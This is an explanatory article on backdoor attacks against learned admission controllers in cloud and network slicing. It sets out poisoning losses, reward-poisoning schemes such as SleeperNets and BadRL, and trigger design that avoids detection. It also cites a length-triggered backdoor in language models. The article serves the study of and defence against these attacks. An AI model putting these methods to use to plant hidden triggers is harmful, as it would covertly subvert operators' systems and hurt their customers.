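# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning admission control in computing services, and their detection

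## How computing services decide which requests to accept, and how models learn to do it

A backdoor attack on machine-learning admission control targets the trained model that a cloud, edge or network operator uses to accept or refuse work when capacity is scarce. The attacker hides a behaviour in the model, which decides normally until a chosen signal appears. The model then accepts or refuses requests as the attacker wants, admitting a job that should have waited or turning away a customer when there was room.

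Most of the evidence on this threat is indirect, because there seem to be no published experiments on models that only admit or refuse requests. The closest experiments attack a cloud job scheduler and the controllers of network slices. Network slices are virtual networks that an operator runs on shared equipment and sells to tenants, and each slice has its own share of capacity. Understanding the attack requires some knowledge of both admission control and backdoors, which researchers have mostly studied separately.

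### A full cluster and two kinds of customer

Admission control is a service's decision to accept or refuse each request. For example, an operator might run a cluster, a group of servers managed as one machine, with a fixed number of slots. Each job occupies one slot until it finishes. Premium customers pay $100 a job and economy customers pay $30. While most slots are free, the operator accepts every job. When only one slot is left and an economy customer requests it, the operator must choose between accepting the job and keeping the slot free for a premium customer who may arrive ten minutes later.

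Operators can accept too many requests or too few. Each new admission raises the risk that services already running will fail, while a strict policy causes needless rejections, as Abbasi, Al-qaness and colleagues (2019) point out in their paper on *Bouncer*, a rule-based scheme that keeps cloud workloads below the infrastructure's capacity. Failures cost money because cloud providers commonly sign a service-level agreement, a contract that sets the promised quality of service and the penalty for missing it.

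Admission control differs from access control, which settles who may use a service at all. A service may still refuse a customer with a valid account because the cluster is full. The term has another meaning in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software containers on clusters. The Kubernetes documentation defines an admission controller as code that intercepts a request to the cluster's control interface after the system has authenticated and authorised the sender, but before it stores the requested object. These controllers mostly enforce configuration rules. Kubernetes (2019) gives the example of LimitRanger, which fills in default resource limits where a request has none and checks explicit limits against a maximum. LimitRanger deals with resources, but it does not weigh a request against a better-paying job that might arrive in an hour, a comparison central to admission control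 in the sense used here.

### What a slot is worth

*Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (Weber, Bušić and Zhu, 2024) models the decision in a standard form. A service has c identical servers and room for S jobs, including those waiting. Jobs of m classes arrive at random, and each job's class is known when it arrives. The state s is the number of jobs already in the system. Accepting a job of class i brings a reward R_i, minus the expected cost of making it wait, and moves the system from s to s + 1. A refused job leaves.

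A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps the state and the request to a decision. *Admission Control of Quasi-Reversible Queueing Systems* (2025) uses a slightly wider definition, in which a policy gives the probability of admitting each class of request in each state, so some decisions may be random. The operator looks for the policy with the highest long-run average revenue.

The best decision follows from a short comparison. Let V(s) be the revenue that the operator can expect from now on with s jobs in the system, provided that all later decisions are good ones. A job arrives and offers a price R. If the operator refuses, the expectation stays at V(s). If the operator accepts, R comes in at once and the expectation becomes V(s + 1), which is usually lower because there is one slot fewer to sell. Accepting is at least as good when R + V(s + 1) ≥ V(s), and therefore when

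R ≥ V(s) − V(s + 1).

The right-hand side is V(s) minus the value of the same state with the job added. This difference is the opportunity cost of accepting the job, or the future revenue the operator gives up by filling the slot now. It is close to zero in an almost empty cluster, because the next customer will still find room. Near capacity, it can exceed what an economy customer pays.

Expected revenue over an infinite horizon is infinite, so Weber and colleagues replace V with a relative value h, which measures how good a state is as a starting point compared with the long-run average. The rule uses only differences between the values of states, so it keeps the same form and accepts class i if its reward exceeds h(s) − h(s + 1).

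Two slots are enough to see the rule produce numbers. Suppose that the cluster has no queue, that jobs last an hour on average, and that one premium and two economy jobs arrive in an average hour. Write ρ for the average hourly revenue, d₀ for the opportunity cost of taking a job into the empty cluster, and d₁ for the cost of filling the last slot. If the operator accepts everyone when the cluster is empty and only premium jobs when one slot is busy, the equation that Weber and colleagues use becomes three lines, one for each state:

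- empty: ρ = (100 − d₀) + 2(30 − d₀)
- one slot busy: ρ = (100 − d₁) + d₀
- both busy: ρ = 2d₁

In the last line, no job can enter, but two jobs finish per hour on average, and each frees a slot worth d₁. The solution is d₀ ≈ $25, d₁ ≈ $42 and ρ ≈ $84 an hour. An economy job brings in $30, which is more than d₀ but less than d₁, confirming the policy assumed at the start. Accepting every job that fits would earn about $75 an hour, and serving only premium customers would earn $80.

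The optimal policy in this example keeps one slot free for premium customers. *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the same comparison to prove a more general result: in a system of identical servers with a finite buffer, the best policy admits each class only up to a certain occupancy, which is lower for classes that pay less. *The Value of Service Rate Flexibility in an M/M/1 Queue* (2012) credits Miller (1969) with a threshold policy for parallel servers without a waiting room, where one preferred class is always admitted if there is space.

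Operators can implement such a policy in two simple forms. A fixed threshold on total occupancy stops all admissions above, say, 90% load. It protects the running jobs but treats the $100 customer and the $30 customer alike. Reserved capacity, which telephone engineers call trunk reservation, sets a separate minimum for each class and accepts a class i request only if at least δ_i units are free. *Exponential penalty function control of loss networks* (2004) states that reserved capacity is optimal when all requests need the same amount of capacity for the same length of time, but not when sizes or durations differ by class or when a request needs capacity on several network links at once.

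Real services often break these conditions. An economy job that will finish in five minutes may deserve the last slot when a twelve-hour job at the same price does not, but a rule that only counts free slots treats them the same. A more flexible rule puts a price on each resource. *A Two-Layer Framework for Joint Online Configuration Selection and Admission Control* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule, accepting a request if its reward exceeds the total price of the resources it would use. One application it gives is serving large language models, where the operator sees the length of the prompt and an estimate of how much computation it will need before deciding. The right prices are hard to find because they depend on future demand, which the operator does not know.

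### Two ways to learn the rule

An admission model is a trained model that decides which requests a service accepts. Operators can train it with supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and the choice determines what an attacker would have to corrupt.

Supervised learning starts from a log. Each entry records the state of the system, the features of a request and a label, which may be the decision that an operator or an older policy made at the time. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model then applies the same pattern to new requests. Anyone who can edit the labels can therefore change what the model learns. Learning from past decisions avoids the expense and risk of experimenting on paying customers, but the model reproduces any mistakes in those decisions. Labels that record whether an accepted job later met its service-level agreement avoid this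 problem, but the log then has no outcomes for the jobs that the operator refused. Shen and colleagues guard against a related bias by storing the reward and resource needs of every request they observe, including refused ones.

A reinforcement-learning model learns without labels by trying decisions, collecting revenue and penalties, and gradually estimating which decision earns more in each state. In Q-learning, the most common textbook version, the model keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run revenue from taking action a in state s. After each decision, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. Once the estimates settle, the model accepts a request whenever Q(s, accept) is at least Q(s, refuse). This is the opportunity-cost rule again, learned from experience instead of computed from known arrival rates. An attacker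 would target the rewards or the experience that such a model learns from.

A model loses revenue while it learns by trial and error, because it must sometimes test the effect of refusing a job that it should accept. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the gap between the best achievable revenue and the revenue collected. Weber and colleagues reduce regret with an algorithm built for this problem. It is given the prices and the number of servers, estimates only the arrival rates, and computes the best policy for the most favourable rates consistent with the data. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per hour approaches zero. Their bound on regret also grows only in proportion to the buffer size, whereas bounds for general-purpose algorithms can grow exponentially with it.

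### Edge flows and network slices

Three recent systems show what admission models use as input and what they optimise. *Optimal Flow Admission Control in Edge Computing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fox, De Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) studies small server sites at the edge of a network that analyse streams of data, with video from street cameras as the running example. When a camera enters an area, its stream goes to one of several servers, and the controller admits or rejects it. The controller's input is the number of active streams of each class on each server, the class of the new stream and its destination server. The reward is the information that the applications on that server gain from the new stream, and it shrinks as similar streams accumulate. The controller must also keep long-run traffic within the capacity of each server's access link. The learning method, DRCPO,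 handles this limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward and adjusting its size until the limit holds.

Fox and colleagues tested DRCPO in simulation, on systems with randomly drawn parameters. It earned about 15% more than a fixed threshold on total occupancy that they had tuned to earn as much as possible within the limit. RCPO, a general-purpose method with two neural networks, took about twice as many training episodes as DRCPO to converge and did no better than the threshold. A learned policy therefore does not necessarily beat a written one, and the gain here came from building the structure of the problem into the learner. Because of the limit, the best policy may have to randomise, in at most one state per server.

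Jacoby, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AWaRe-SAC*, study slices on high-frequency radio links, where heavy rain can cut capacity to zero. Tenants request a slice of a given type, throughput and duration, and the operator pays a penalty for every minute in which an admitted slice gets less than it was promised. The system combines both kinds of learning. A forecaster, trained by supervised learning on past signal measurements, predicts the link's signal over the next five minutes and the uncertainty of that prediction. A Q-learning controller then decides whether to admit the slice from three inputs: how many slices of each of twelve types are active, the type of the new request, and in how many of the next five minutes the link could carry the extra slice. The controller's reward for admitting a slice is the full price minus a deduction that grows with the predicted risk of a shortfall, and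 its reward for refusing is zero.

The tests were simulations using recorded signal measurements from a community network in New York City and recorded traffic from 520 residential units. On the most volatile links, the predictive methods earned up to 3.5 times as much as a greedy rule that admits whatever fits, and learning methods without a forecast earned about 1.7 times as much. On calm links, nearly all the methods performed alike. Jacoby and colleagues trained the Q-learning controller on the whole collection of traces and then scored it on one-hour pieces of the same collection, so the revenue figures are weak evidence of how it would perform in weather outside the training data. Because the controller acts on the forecaster's output, a corrupted forecast could change which requests are admitted even if the controller itself is unaltered.

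A slice may also need processors, memory and bandwidth at several sites at once. In *Data-Driven Online Slice Admission Control and Resource Allocation in NextG Mobile Networks*, Sulaiman, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a price for each resource that rises exponentially with its utilisation. For every request, the system finds the cheapest feasible placement at current prices and admits the slice if its value exceeds that cost. This makes the opportunity cost explicit. The system learns only two parameters of the price curve, by trying a grid of values on simulated instances and keeping the pair that brings in the most revenue.

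In simulations of a 52-node Italian metropolitan network, with resource demands measured on a testbed and arrivals drawn from Microsoft Azure records, this method earned 59% more than a greedy placement rule. It earned 32% more than a deep reinforcement-learning method and 27% more than a planner that had perfect forecasts of arrivals but planned only an hour ahead. The gain came from refusing slices that would have stayed for a long time. Admitted slices stayed for 1.55 hours on average, while those the system chose to refuse would have stayed for 9.33. The other methods were much worse at separating short stays from long ones.

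Sulaiman and colleagues also stress that an operator can trace each decision their method makes from utilisation through price and cost to the answer. An operator cannot trace the rival deep-learning method's decisions this way, because its network of learned weights turns the system's state directly into an admission score. A large neural network also has plenty of room for a backdoor's hidden exception, which would be hard to fit into a price curve with two tuned parameters.

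### What makes an attack a backdoor

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey mainly about image classifiers, provides the basic terms. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a trigger is present. In the survey's standard example, the attacker stamps a small black square on the corner of some training images and relabels them as class 0. The trained model classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns class 0 to any image with the square.

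Applying these definitions to admission control requires a short inference. The trigger would be a feature of a request, a combination of features, such as an unusual pairing of requested memory and job length, or a sequence of events in the system. The target label would become a target decision, either "accept" or "refuse". An attacker who wants free capacity would choose "accept" for jobs that carry the trigger, and one who wants to hurt a competitor would choose "refuse" for the competitor's jobs.

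Poisoning means tampering with training data or rewards to change what a model learns. Li and colleagues call it the most widely used way to plant a backdoor, although attackers can also alter a model's parameters directly. Much poisoning involves no trigger. If someone relabels enough economy jobs as "refuse", the model turns economy jobs away every day, and the operator has a fair chance of noticing this in the ordinary acceptance figures. A backdoor does damage only when its trigger is present, so the figures for ordinary traffic can look unchanged.

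An attacker can also fool a model without tampering with its training, by crafting an input at run time. Such an input, called an adversarial example, exploits a mistake the model already makes, and the attacker has to search for that mistake, typically by probing the trained model or a copy. A backdoor attacker creates the mistake in advance and already knows what triggers it. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor that came in through the data, but may well leave the model open to adversarial examples.

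Flooding, in which an attacker sends so many requests that capacity runs out, does not require a flaw in the model. When a cluster is crowded, V(s) − V(s + 1) is high and a correct policy refuses most new requests, so customers suffer even though the model is working as designed. A backdoor can make the model refuse a single request even when the cluster is half empty.

Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target decision. An attacker wants both to be high, since poor clean performance would give the operator a reason to inspect or replace the model. Li and colleagues can express clean performance as accuracy because every picture in image classification has a correct label. An admission model trained on revenue has no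 correct answer for each request, so its clean performance has to be measured over whole runs of the system, as average revenue, penalties paid, or blocking probability, which is the share of requests lost because no capacity is free.

Attack success rate is harder to interpret in this setting than it is for images. In simulations by Sulaiman and colleagues, a clean policy admitted just under 80% of requests. If the target decision is "accept", an attack success rate of 80% against such a policy could mean that the trigger does nothing. The same problem arises with "refuse" at busy hours, when a clean model refuses most jobs. The informative measure is the difference in how often the backdoored model and a clean one make the target decision on the same triggered requests, with the system in the same state.

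## How a backdoor gets into an admission model and what sets it off

Few operators build an admission model entirely on their own. Customers' requests fill the training log, a contractor or cloud service may run the training, and much of the code comes from public libraries. Each gives outsiders some influence over what the model learns. Researchers have shown how to exploit that influence in video games, simulated robots, network traffic records, image classifiers and language models. The same mechanisms should, by inference, work on admission models, but the success rates in those other settings do not predict what an attacker would achieve against an admission model.

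### Who can tamper with the model

The training log is open to the most people, because every customer writes to it. An employee or data contractor who can edit the log could add the trigger to old entries and change their labels to the target decision. A customer has less control, because they can add requests but the operator's system labels them.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, studied an attacker in this weaker position who targets models that classify network traffic, for example as benign or malicious. The attacker can add connections to the network but cannot change or remove existing traffic, and does not alter any labels. The attacker also has a small labelled sample of similar traffic and can query the deployed model. Under these limits, the attack worked with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned. It worked on both neural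 networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, so a backdoor does not require a large neural network.

A cloud customer could try something similar by sending requests with the trigger when the cluster is nearly empty, so that the log pairs the trigger with "accept". However, the log also records how empty the cluster was, so the model can learn to predict those acceptances from the free capacity alone. There seems to be no published test of whether a customer could overcome this.

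An outsourced trainer has far more control and can change the state the model sees, the action the model takes and the reward it receives at every training step. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an early demonstration of backdoors in reinforcement learning, calls this the strong attacker. *BACKDOORL* (2021) also assumes a developer who can depart from normal training at will. In that scenario, the customer can inspect the program for odd structures but cannot find behaviour stored in the network's weights.

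Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. Severi and colleagues consider the outside trainer an outdated threat in cybersecurity, because companies there are increasingly reluctant to trust one. But an intruder on the operator's own training server would have the same powers. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, concede that a compromised server sounds like a strong assumption but argue that such breaches are common, citing a count of 5,175 in Verizon's 2024 report. An intruder with that much access could do cruder damage immediately, so a backdoor makes most sense for someone who expects to lose access and wants the effect to last.

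Other attacks do not require access to the operator's training run. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two that work through downloads. One of them, TrojanentRL, corrupts the rollout buffer, library code that stores recent experience for the learner. Every model trained with that buffer inherits the backdoor, even if the operator retrains from scratch or changes the network design.

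In InfrectroRL, the attacker takes a trained model, edits some of its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. This needs no training data and only minutes of computing. The edit makes one chain of neurons respond to the trigger and force the target action. On ordinary inputs, the network behaves like the original with that chain removed, so it loses only what the chain contributed to performance. A small admission network has fewer redundant neurons than a game-playing one, so the loss might be easier to notice.

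Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. InfrectroRL produced the target action on more than 99% of triggered steps in every game and kept at least 85% of the clean score. TrojanentRL's success rate was above 96% in three games and below 32% in the other three. To show that tampered components reach users, Vyas and colleagues cite real incidents such as torchtriton, a malicious package that software installers fetched in place of a genuine one. None of these incidents involved a backdoored reinforcement-learning component.

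*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025), a doctoral thesis, adds an attack on a cleanly trained model that is already running. The attack uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attacker would need to run code on the same machine, which is conceivable on shared servers. Vyas tested the thesis's attacks only on benchmark games and grid worlds, and lists moving from simulated to real Rowhammer attacks as future work.

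In mobile networks, an operator might download an admission model. The Open RAN approach lets operators install control programs called xApps on their radio network. *Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* (2023) proposes running a learned service admission controller as an xApp, but the attack it considers is adversarial input at run time. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) considers an adversary who publishes a backdoored policy for an xApp. The operator can run the policy and watch its outputs but cannot see inside it. Together, the two papers describe a plausible route to a backdoored admission model, though neither tests one.

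An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the reward signal or the simulator. Kiourti and colleagues describe a weak attacker who supplies a tampered training environment and can change states and rewards, but not the model's actions. For an admission model, this attacker could be the vendor of a traffic simulator or anyone who can alter the billing and penalty records used to calculate the reward. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two simulated walking and hopping robots by poisoning rewards. Performance fell by 2.18% and 4.59% without the trigger, and by up to 82.31% and 71.27% with it.

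Outsiders can sometimes influence rewards without access to the training system. *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) describes a jammer that uses radio interference to make requests fail. The slicing controller learns from the rewards of accepted requests, so the failures distort what it learns. This attack has no trigger and only makes the controller perform worse. A customer might have a similar but weaker influence if the reward includes penalties that the customer can increase by filing claims.

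Periodic retraining reopens all these routes. A customer who failed to poison one version can try again before the next, and can send test requests in between to see what changed. Retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*. If an admission model's own decisions become the labels for the next version, any triggered requests it accepted become new training examples of the backdoor.

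### Learning two things at once

In supervised learning, training for both clean performance and attack success means minimising a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + λ · (1/M) Σ ℓ(f_θ(T(x)), y*)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ(x) for its output on request x, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The left-hand sum runs over N clean requests with their unaltered labels y. The right-hand sum runs over M requests to which the function T has added the trigger, all labelled with the target decision y*. The coefficient λ sets how much the triggered requests count.

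An outsourced trainer can choose λ freely. Someone who can only poison the log does not need access to the formula. Wen and colleagues explain that when the operator trains on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples with an ordinary loss, that loss amounts to the same sum with λ = M/N. With 100 poisoned entries (M) among 100,000 clean ones (N), λ is 0.001.

Such a small weight can be enough because the two losses concern different requests. If almost no clean request contains the trigger, the clean loss barely depends on how the model handles triggered requests, so the poisoned examples determine its behavior on them. The model only has to be flexible enough to treat these requests as an exception, which a decision tree can do with an extra branch.

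The losses on honest and poisoned entries start to conflict when honest requests happen to contain the trigger. Suppose that ten honest requests in the log contain it, the operator refused eight of them, and the attacker adds 90 more labelled "accept". If the model's inputs don't distinguish the two groups, standard training pushes its acceptance probability for such requests towards the share labelled "accept", which is 92%. If the trigger is more common, and the log has 900 honest requests containing it, of which the operator refused 720, the same 90 poisoned entries raise the acceptance probability only from 20% to 27%. For a stronger effect, the attacker would have to poison far more of the log or choose a rarer trigger.

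*Stop-and-Go* (2020) plants a backdoor in a controller that reduces traffic jams. The backdoored controller must have a high probability of coming close to the attacker's chosen false output on trigger inputs, and a high probability of matching the original controller on all other inputs.

### Teaching a decision through false rewards

Reinforcement learning has no labels to change, so the attacker changes the reward. Kiourti and colleagues did this to models learning to play six Atari games. At regular intervals during training, they stamped a small patch on the game screen. The model then received a reward of +1 if it took the target action and −1 if it took any other. On all other steps, it received its true reward.

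The negative reward is as important as the positive one. The learning method in these tests, called actor-critic, strengthens an action according to its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the estimate described earlier, and V(s) is its average over the actions that the model currently takes in state s. Suppose that in a triggered state the model picks the target action half the time, and receives +1 for it and −1 for any other action. Leaving later rewards aside, the average is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. Each update then makes the target action more likely. If every action earned +1, the average would also be +1 and no action would have an advantage.

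The strong attacker speeds this up by forcing the target action on half of the poisoned steps and a different action on the rest. The weak attacker must wait for the model to try the target action on its own. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make performance collapse when the trigger appeared.

Later tests of TrojDRL on the game Breakout gave very different results. Vyas and colleagues found that the trigger produced the target action only 27% of the time, while Rathbun and colleagues measured 99.8% with a different learning algorithm and their own settings. A success rate from one system is therefore a poor guide to another, and neither of these tests used an admission model.

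Rathbun and colleagues also use two small decision problems to prove that fixed rewards can fail however large they are. In one, the wrong action leads to a long series of later rewards that outweigh the single bonus for the target action, so a model that learns well ignores the trigger.

The same thing can happen in the two-slot cluster described earlier, where filling the last slot costs about $42 in future revenue. Suppose the attacker replaces the price of a triggered job with +c if the model accepts and −c if it refuses, but does this too rarely to change what a slot is worth. Accepting the job is then worth c − 42 and refusing it −c, so the model learns to accept only if c is more than about $21. When the cluster is empty, accepting a job costs about $25 in future revenue, so c only has to exceed about $13. If c were $15, the model would learn to accept triggered economy jobs when the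 cluster is empty, which it does anyway, but to refuse them when one slot is left. The ±1 used in the Atari tests, read as dollars, would be too small to make the model accept triggered jobs in either case.

A very large bonus creates a different problem, as the other constructed example shows. There the model can reach its goal by a fast path or a slow one. The slow path passes through more states and collects more bonuses, so the model learns to prefer it even when no trigger is present. In the cluster, the model can earn a bonus only when it has a free slot to offer. A huge bonus would lead the model to overvalue free slots and start turning away ordinary economy jobs. Clean revenue would fall, and the operator might investigate.

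SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the situation. In a triggered state, the model receives

r = 1[a = a*] − γV(s′)

The bracket equals 1 if the model takes the target action a* and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. When the model evaluates its action, it adds γV(s′) to the reward it received. This cancels the γV(s′) subtracted in the reward, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, whatever the load on the system. A matching correction to the previous step's reward keeps the trigger from influencing earlier decisions. In the two-slot cluster, the subtraction would cancel the $25 or $42 automatically, so the same bonus would work in both states.

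Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes the target action in triggered states and behaves optimally everywhere else. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, that the attacker knows the true values and that training finds the best policy. In practice, the attacker waits until the model completes an episode, such as one game, and estimates the values from the rewards it collected. This requires control over the training process. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that models trained on a fixed dataset would be easier to attack, because the attacker would only have to alter the data, but they do not test this. An admission model trained on logged decisions, to avoid experimenting on customers, would be one such model.

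The tests covered six environments, including highway driving and Bitcoin trading. SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in all of them, averaged over three training runs each, and the models kept on average at least 96.5% of the return of models trained without the attack. On the highway-merging task, a version of TrojDRL that could not control actions succeeded 57.2% of the time. These results are for the best settings. With much smaller bonuses, SleeperNets succeeded only about 30% of the time on highway merging. Its corrections to the rewards can also become very large, so an operator who checks rewards for outliers might detect the attack.

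Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, try to poison as few steps as possible. They estimate how much reward the model would lose by taking the target action instead of the best one, and poison only the states where this loss is greatest. In the two-slot cluster with "accept" as the target decision, the attacker would poison states where an economy job requests the last slot. Accepting that job brings in $30 but costs about $42 in future revenue, a net loss of about $12. Poisoning the same request in an empty cluster would achieve nothing, because accepting is already correct there.

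BadRL also adjusts the trigger so that learning to recognise it fits in with learning the main task. In Pong and Breakout, Cui and colleagues poisoned only 0.003% of training steps, and the trigger then produced the target action every time. In Qbert and Space Invaders, 0.002% was enough.

Although the poisoned share was small, the attacker had extensive access. In the main results, the attacker could override the model's actions during training and practise on a simulator of the clean environment. A version of the attack that changed only states and rewards was less successful. When Vyas and colleagues reran BadRL, it produced the target action about half the time in Qbert, compared with 100% in the original paper. The 0.003% figure therefore shows that very light poisoning can work under favourable conditions, but it does not establish a level below which an operator is safe or at which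 an admission model would fail.

### What can serve as a trigger

An attacker can change a few of the thousands of pixels on a game screen without affecting the game. A request for computing capacity has only a handful of fields, and the operator charges for some and checks others. For example, requesting more memory costs more, and the operator can compare a claimed priority class with the customer's contract.

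In their Bitcoin test, Rathbun and colleagues gave the model prices and trading volumes, and added a yes-or-no field as the trigger instead of altering any of these. They reasoned that a changed price might make the target action correct, so that the model would only be responding to false information. The same ambiguity arises with admission models. If the trigger includes a very large memory request, refusing the job may be the right decision. A field unrelated to cost, such as a label chosen by the customer, would avoid this ambiguity, but an operator has little reason to feed it to the model.

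An attacker can instead use an unusual combination of ordinary field values as the trigger. Suppose customers choose among 64 memory sizes and 48 job lengths, evenly and independently. Any particular pairing then appears on average once in 3,072 requests, so a service with 100,000 requests a day would see it by accident about 33 times a day. Adding a field with 16 possible values reduces this to about two. Real customers favour certain standard sizes, so odd pairings would be rarer than these figures suggest. Any customer can produce such a trigger at any time by paying for the job.

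Some admission models receive too little information about each request for a trigger made from the request alone to work. The edge controller of Fox and colleagues receives only a new request's class and destination server, and the slice controller in *AWaRe-SAC* receives only its type, one of twelve. Such a trigger would have to cover a whole class of customers, and the operator would probably notice the change in ordinary acceptance figures.

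Attackers can also target models whose inputs summarise many events. Severi and colleagues worked with traffic records that summarise all the connections of one internal address over 30 seconds as counts, total bytes, the shortest and longest connection, and similar features. They identified the features that most influence the classifier, then looked for real connections that would produce the values they wanted. The attacker can only add traffic, so totals can rise but not fall, and each added connection must follow the rules of its protocol. The researchers also used a statistical model of normal traffic to make the additions less conspicuous. An admission model that receives a summary of recent demand would be open to the same approach, since any customer can change the summary by sending more requests.

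The choice of trigger also depends on whose requests the attacker wants to affect. An attacker who wants their own jobs accepted can put the trigger in those jobs. If the aim is to have a competitor's requests refused, the competitor writes the requests, so the trigger must be something they contain anyway, such as a typical combination of sizes, or a condition that the attacker creates in the system just before the requests arrive.

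A pattern of arrivals could create such a condition. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which appear in a single state, from sequential triggers, which extend over several time steps. In *BACKDOORL*, the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent in a competitive game, after which the backdoored player tries to lose as quickly as possible. The attacker makes only legal moves and never tampers with the player's inputs. A customer sending a series of requests is in a similar position. One published attack on a cloud job scheduler, covered in the next section, also uses a pattern over time.

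An admission model can react to a sequence of requests only if it has a memory, its inputs include recent arrivals, or the sequence leaves a recognisable mark on the current state, such as the number of active jobs of each type. *ORAN-DEFEND* describes a more general trigger, which depends on the whole history of observations and alters the observations the model receives, while the real system continues from its true state. This would require an attacker who can falsify the operator's measurements. A customer can change the true state by sending requests, without such access.

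Other customers' requests can interrupt the attacker's sequence. In a service with 100,000 requests spread evenly over the day, slightly more than one arrives each second. If the attacker sends six requests within half a second, the chance that no other request arrives between them is a little over one half. The attacker can easily make accidental matches rare by using a longer sequence. With ten equally common types of request, a particular sequence of four occurs by chance about ten times a day in such a service, and a sequence of six about once in ten days. The attacker pays each time they send the sequence, because the operator will accept and charge for at least some of the jobs.

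The load on the system can also be a trigger, and the attacker may not need to do anything to set it off. *Stop-and-Go* describes a similar backdoor in a vehicle controller, where a particular combination of sensor readings makes the controller accelerate the vehicle when it should not.

A broad load condition, such as occupancy above 90%, would occur on every busy day, so the log would contain many unpoisoned decisions at that load. These would work against the poisoned examples in training. A narrow condition, such as exactly 37 streams of one class and 12 of another on the same server, would be rare enough to avoid this conflict. But no single customer could reliably produce it, because a customer can raise the load by sending jobs but has little power to lower it.

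Two attacks from 2026 show that ordinary operating quantities can set off a backdoor. Wen and colleagues used the length of a language model's input as the trigger. The text looks normal, and the backdoor activates when the length passes a threshold, falls within a band or equals an exact number. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor. An attacker who uses the model can choose the input length, but an innocent user can also set off the threshold version unknowingly when a long conversation grows past the limit. An admission model for the language-model services mentioned earlier could also receive the length of each prompt, so a backdoor in it could use the same trigger, although nobody seems to have tested this.

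*Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that depends on batch size, the number of images a model processes together. The attack targets image classifiers built from many small sub-networks, called experts, each of which can process only a limited amount of data per batch. An early layer contains the backdoor, and a later layer cancels its effect. In large batches, the experts in the later layer run out of capacity and skip some of the data, so the cancellation fails. The backdoor succeeded 76–87% of the time in large batches, compared with less than 9% in small ones.

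The attacker in this study supplies the model and its recommended settings, which reduce the experts' capacity as batches grow. The backdoor activates only when the load is heavy and the image contains a visual trigger. Wen and colleagues likewise built backdoors that require both a certain length and a certain piece of text.

An attacker on an admission model could combine conditions in the same way to reduce accidental activations. If a load condition held for a tenth of all requests, the pairing of memory size and job length that appears 33 times a day would coincide with it about three times a day. The attacker would then have to wait for a busy period or pay to create one.

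## What experiments on backdoored schedulers and resource controllers have found

There seem to be no published experiments on backdoored admission models. The closest evidence comes from attacks on a model that assigns cloud jobs to machines and a model that divides radio capacity between network slices. Unlike an admission model, neither can reject work. Another study examines how a backdoor spreads between edge servers that train a model together.

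### Attacks on admission and slicing models without a backdoor

Researchers have attacked learned admission controllers without using backdoors. The attacker in *Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* tries to mislead a clean admission model at run time with a made-up system state, without knowing the model's design, weights or training data. This attack doesn't show whether someone could train a hidden trigger into such a model.

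*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) studies a jamming attack similar to the one that Shi and colleagues described. The jammer trains a model to imitate the slicing model and uses it to choose which transmissions to disrupt, causing the operator to break its service-level agreements. Once the jamming stops, the slicing model gradually recovers, because each new reward corrects its estimates a little.

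A backdoor would probably not fade in the same way, because ordinary operation without the trigger produces no experience that contradicts the hidden behaviour.

### A trigger spread over several jobs

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a simulated cloud scheduler. The cloud has ten virtual machines, five suited to heavy computation and five to reading and writing data. Jobs of both kinds arrive at random in equal numbers. The model assigns each job to a machine's queue based on the job's type and length and the waiting time at nine of the machines. Yu and colleagues hid the tenth waiting time to imitate the incomplete information available to real systems.

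The reward is the time a job would need on an idle, suitable machine, divided by the time it took from arrival to completion. An average job contains 200 million instructions and each machine processes 2 billion a second, so the job needs 0.1 seconds. If it starts at once on a suitable machine, the reward is 1. If it first waits 0.3 seconds, it takes 0.4 seconds in all and the reward is 0.25. An unsuitable machine is supposed to take longer, but the formula in the paper halves the time. This is probably a misprint, since the reward could then exceed the stated maximum of 1.

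The attacker is an outsourced trainer, but the user chooses the network design and supplies the data. Activating the backdoor takes much less access than planting it, because the trigger is in the jobs, which any customer can submit. The scheduler's decisions do not affect which jobs arrive, so they cannot remove the trigger.

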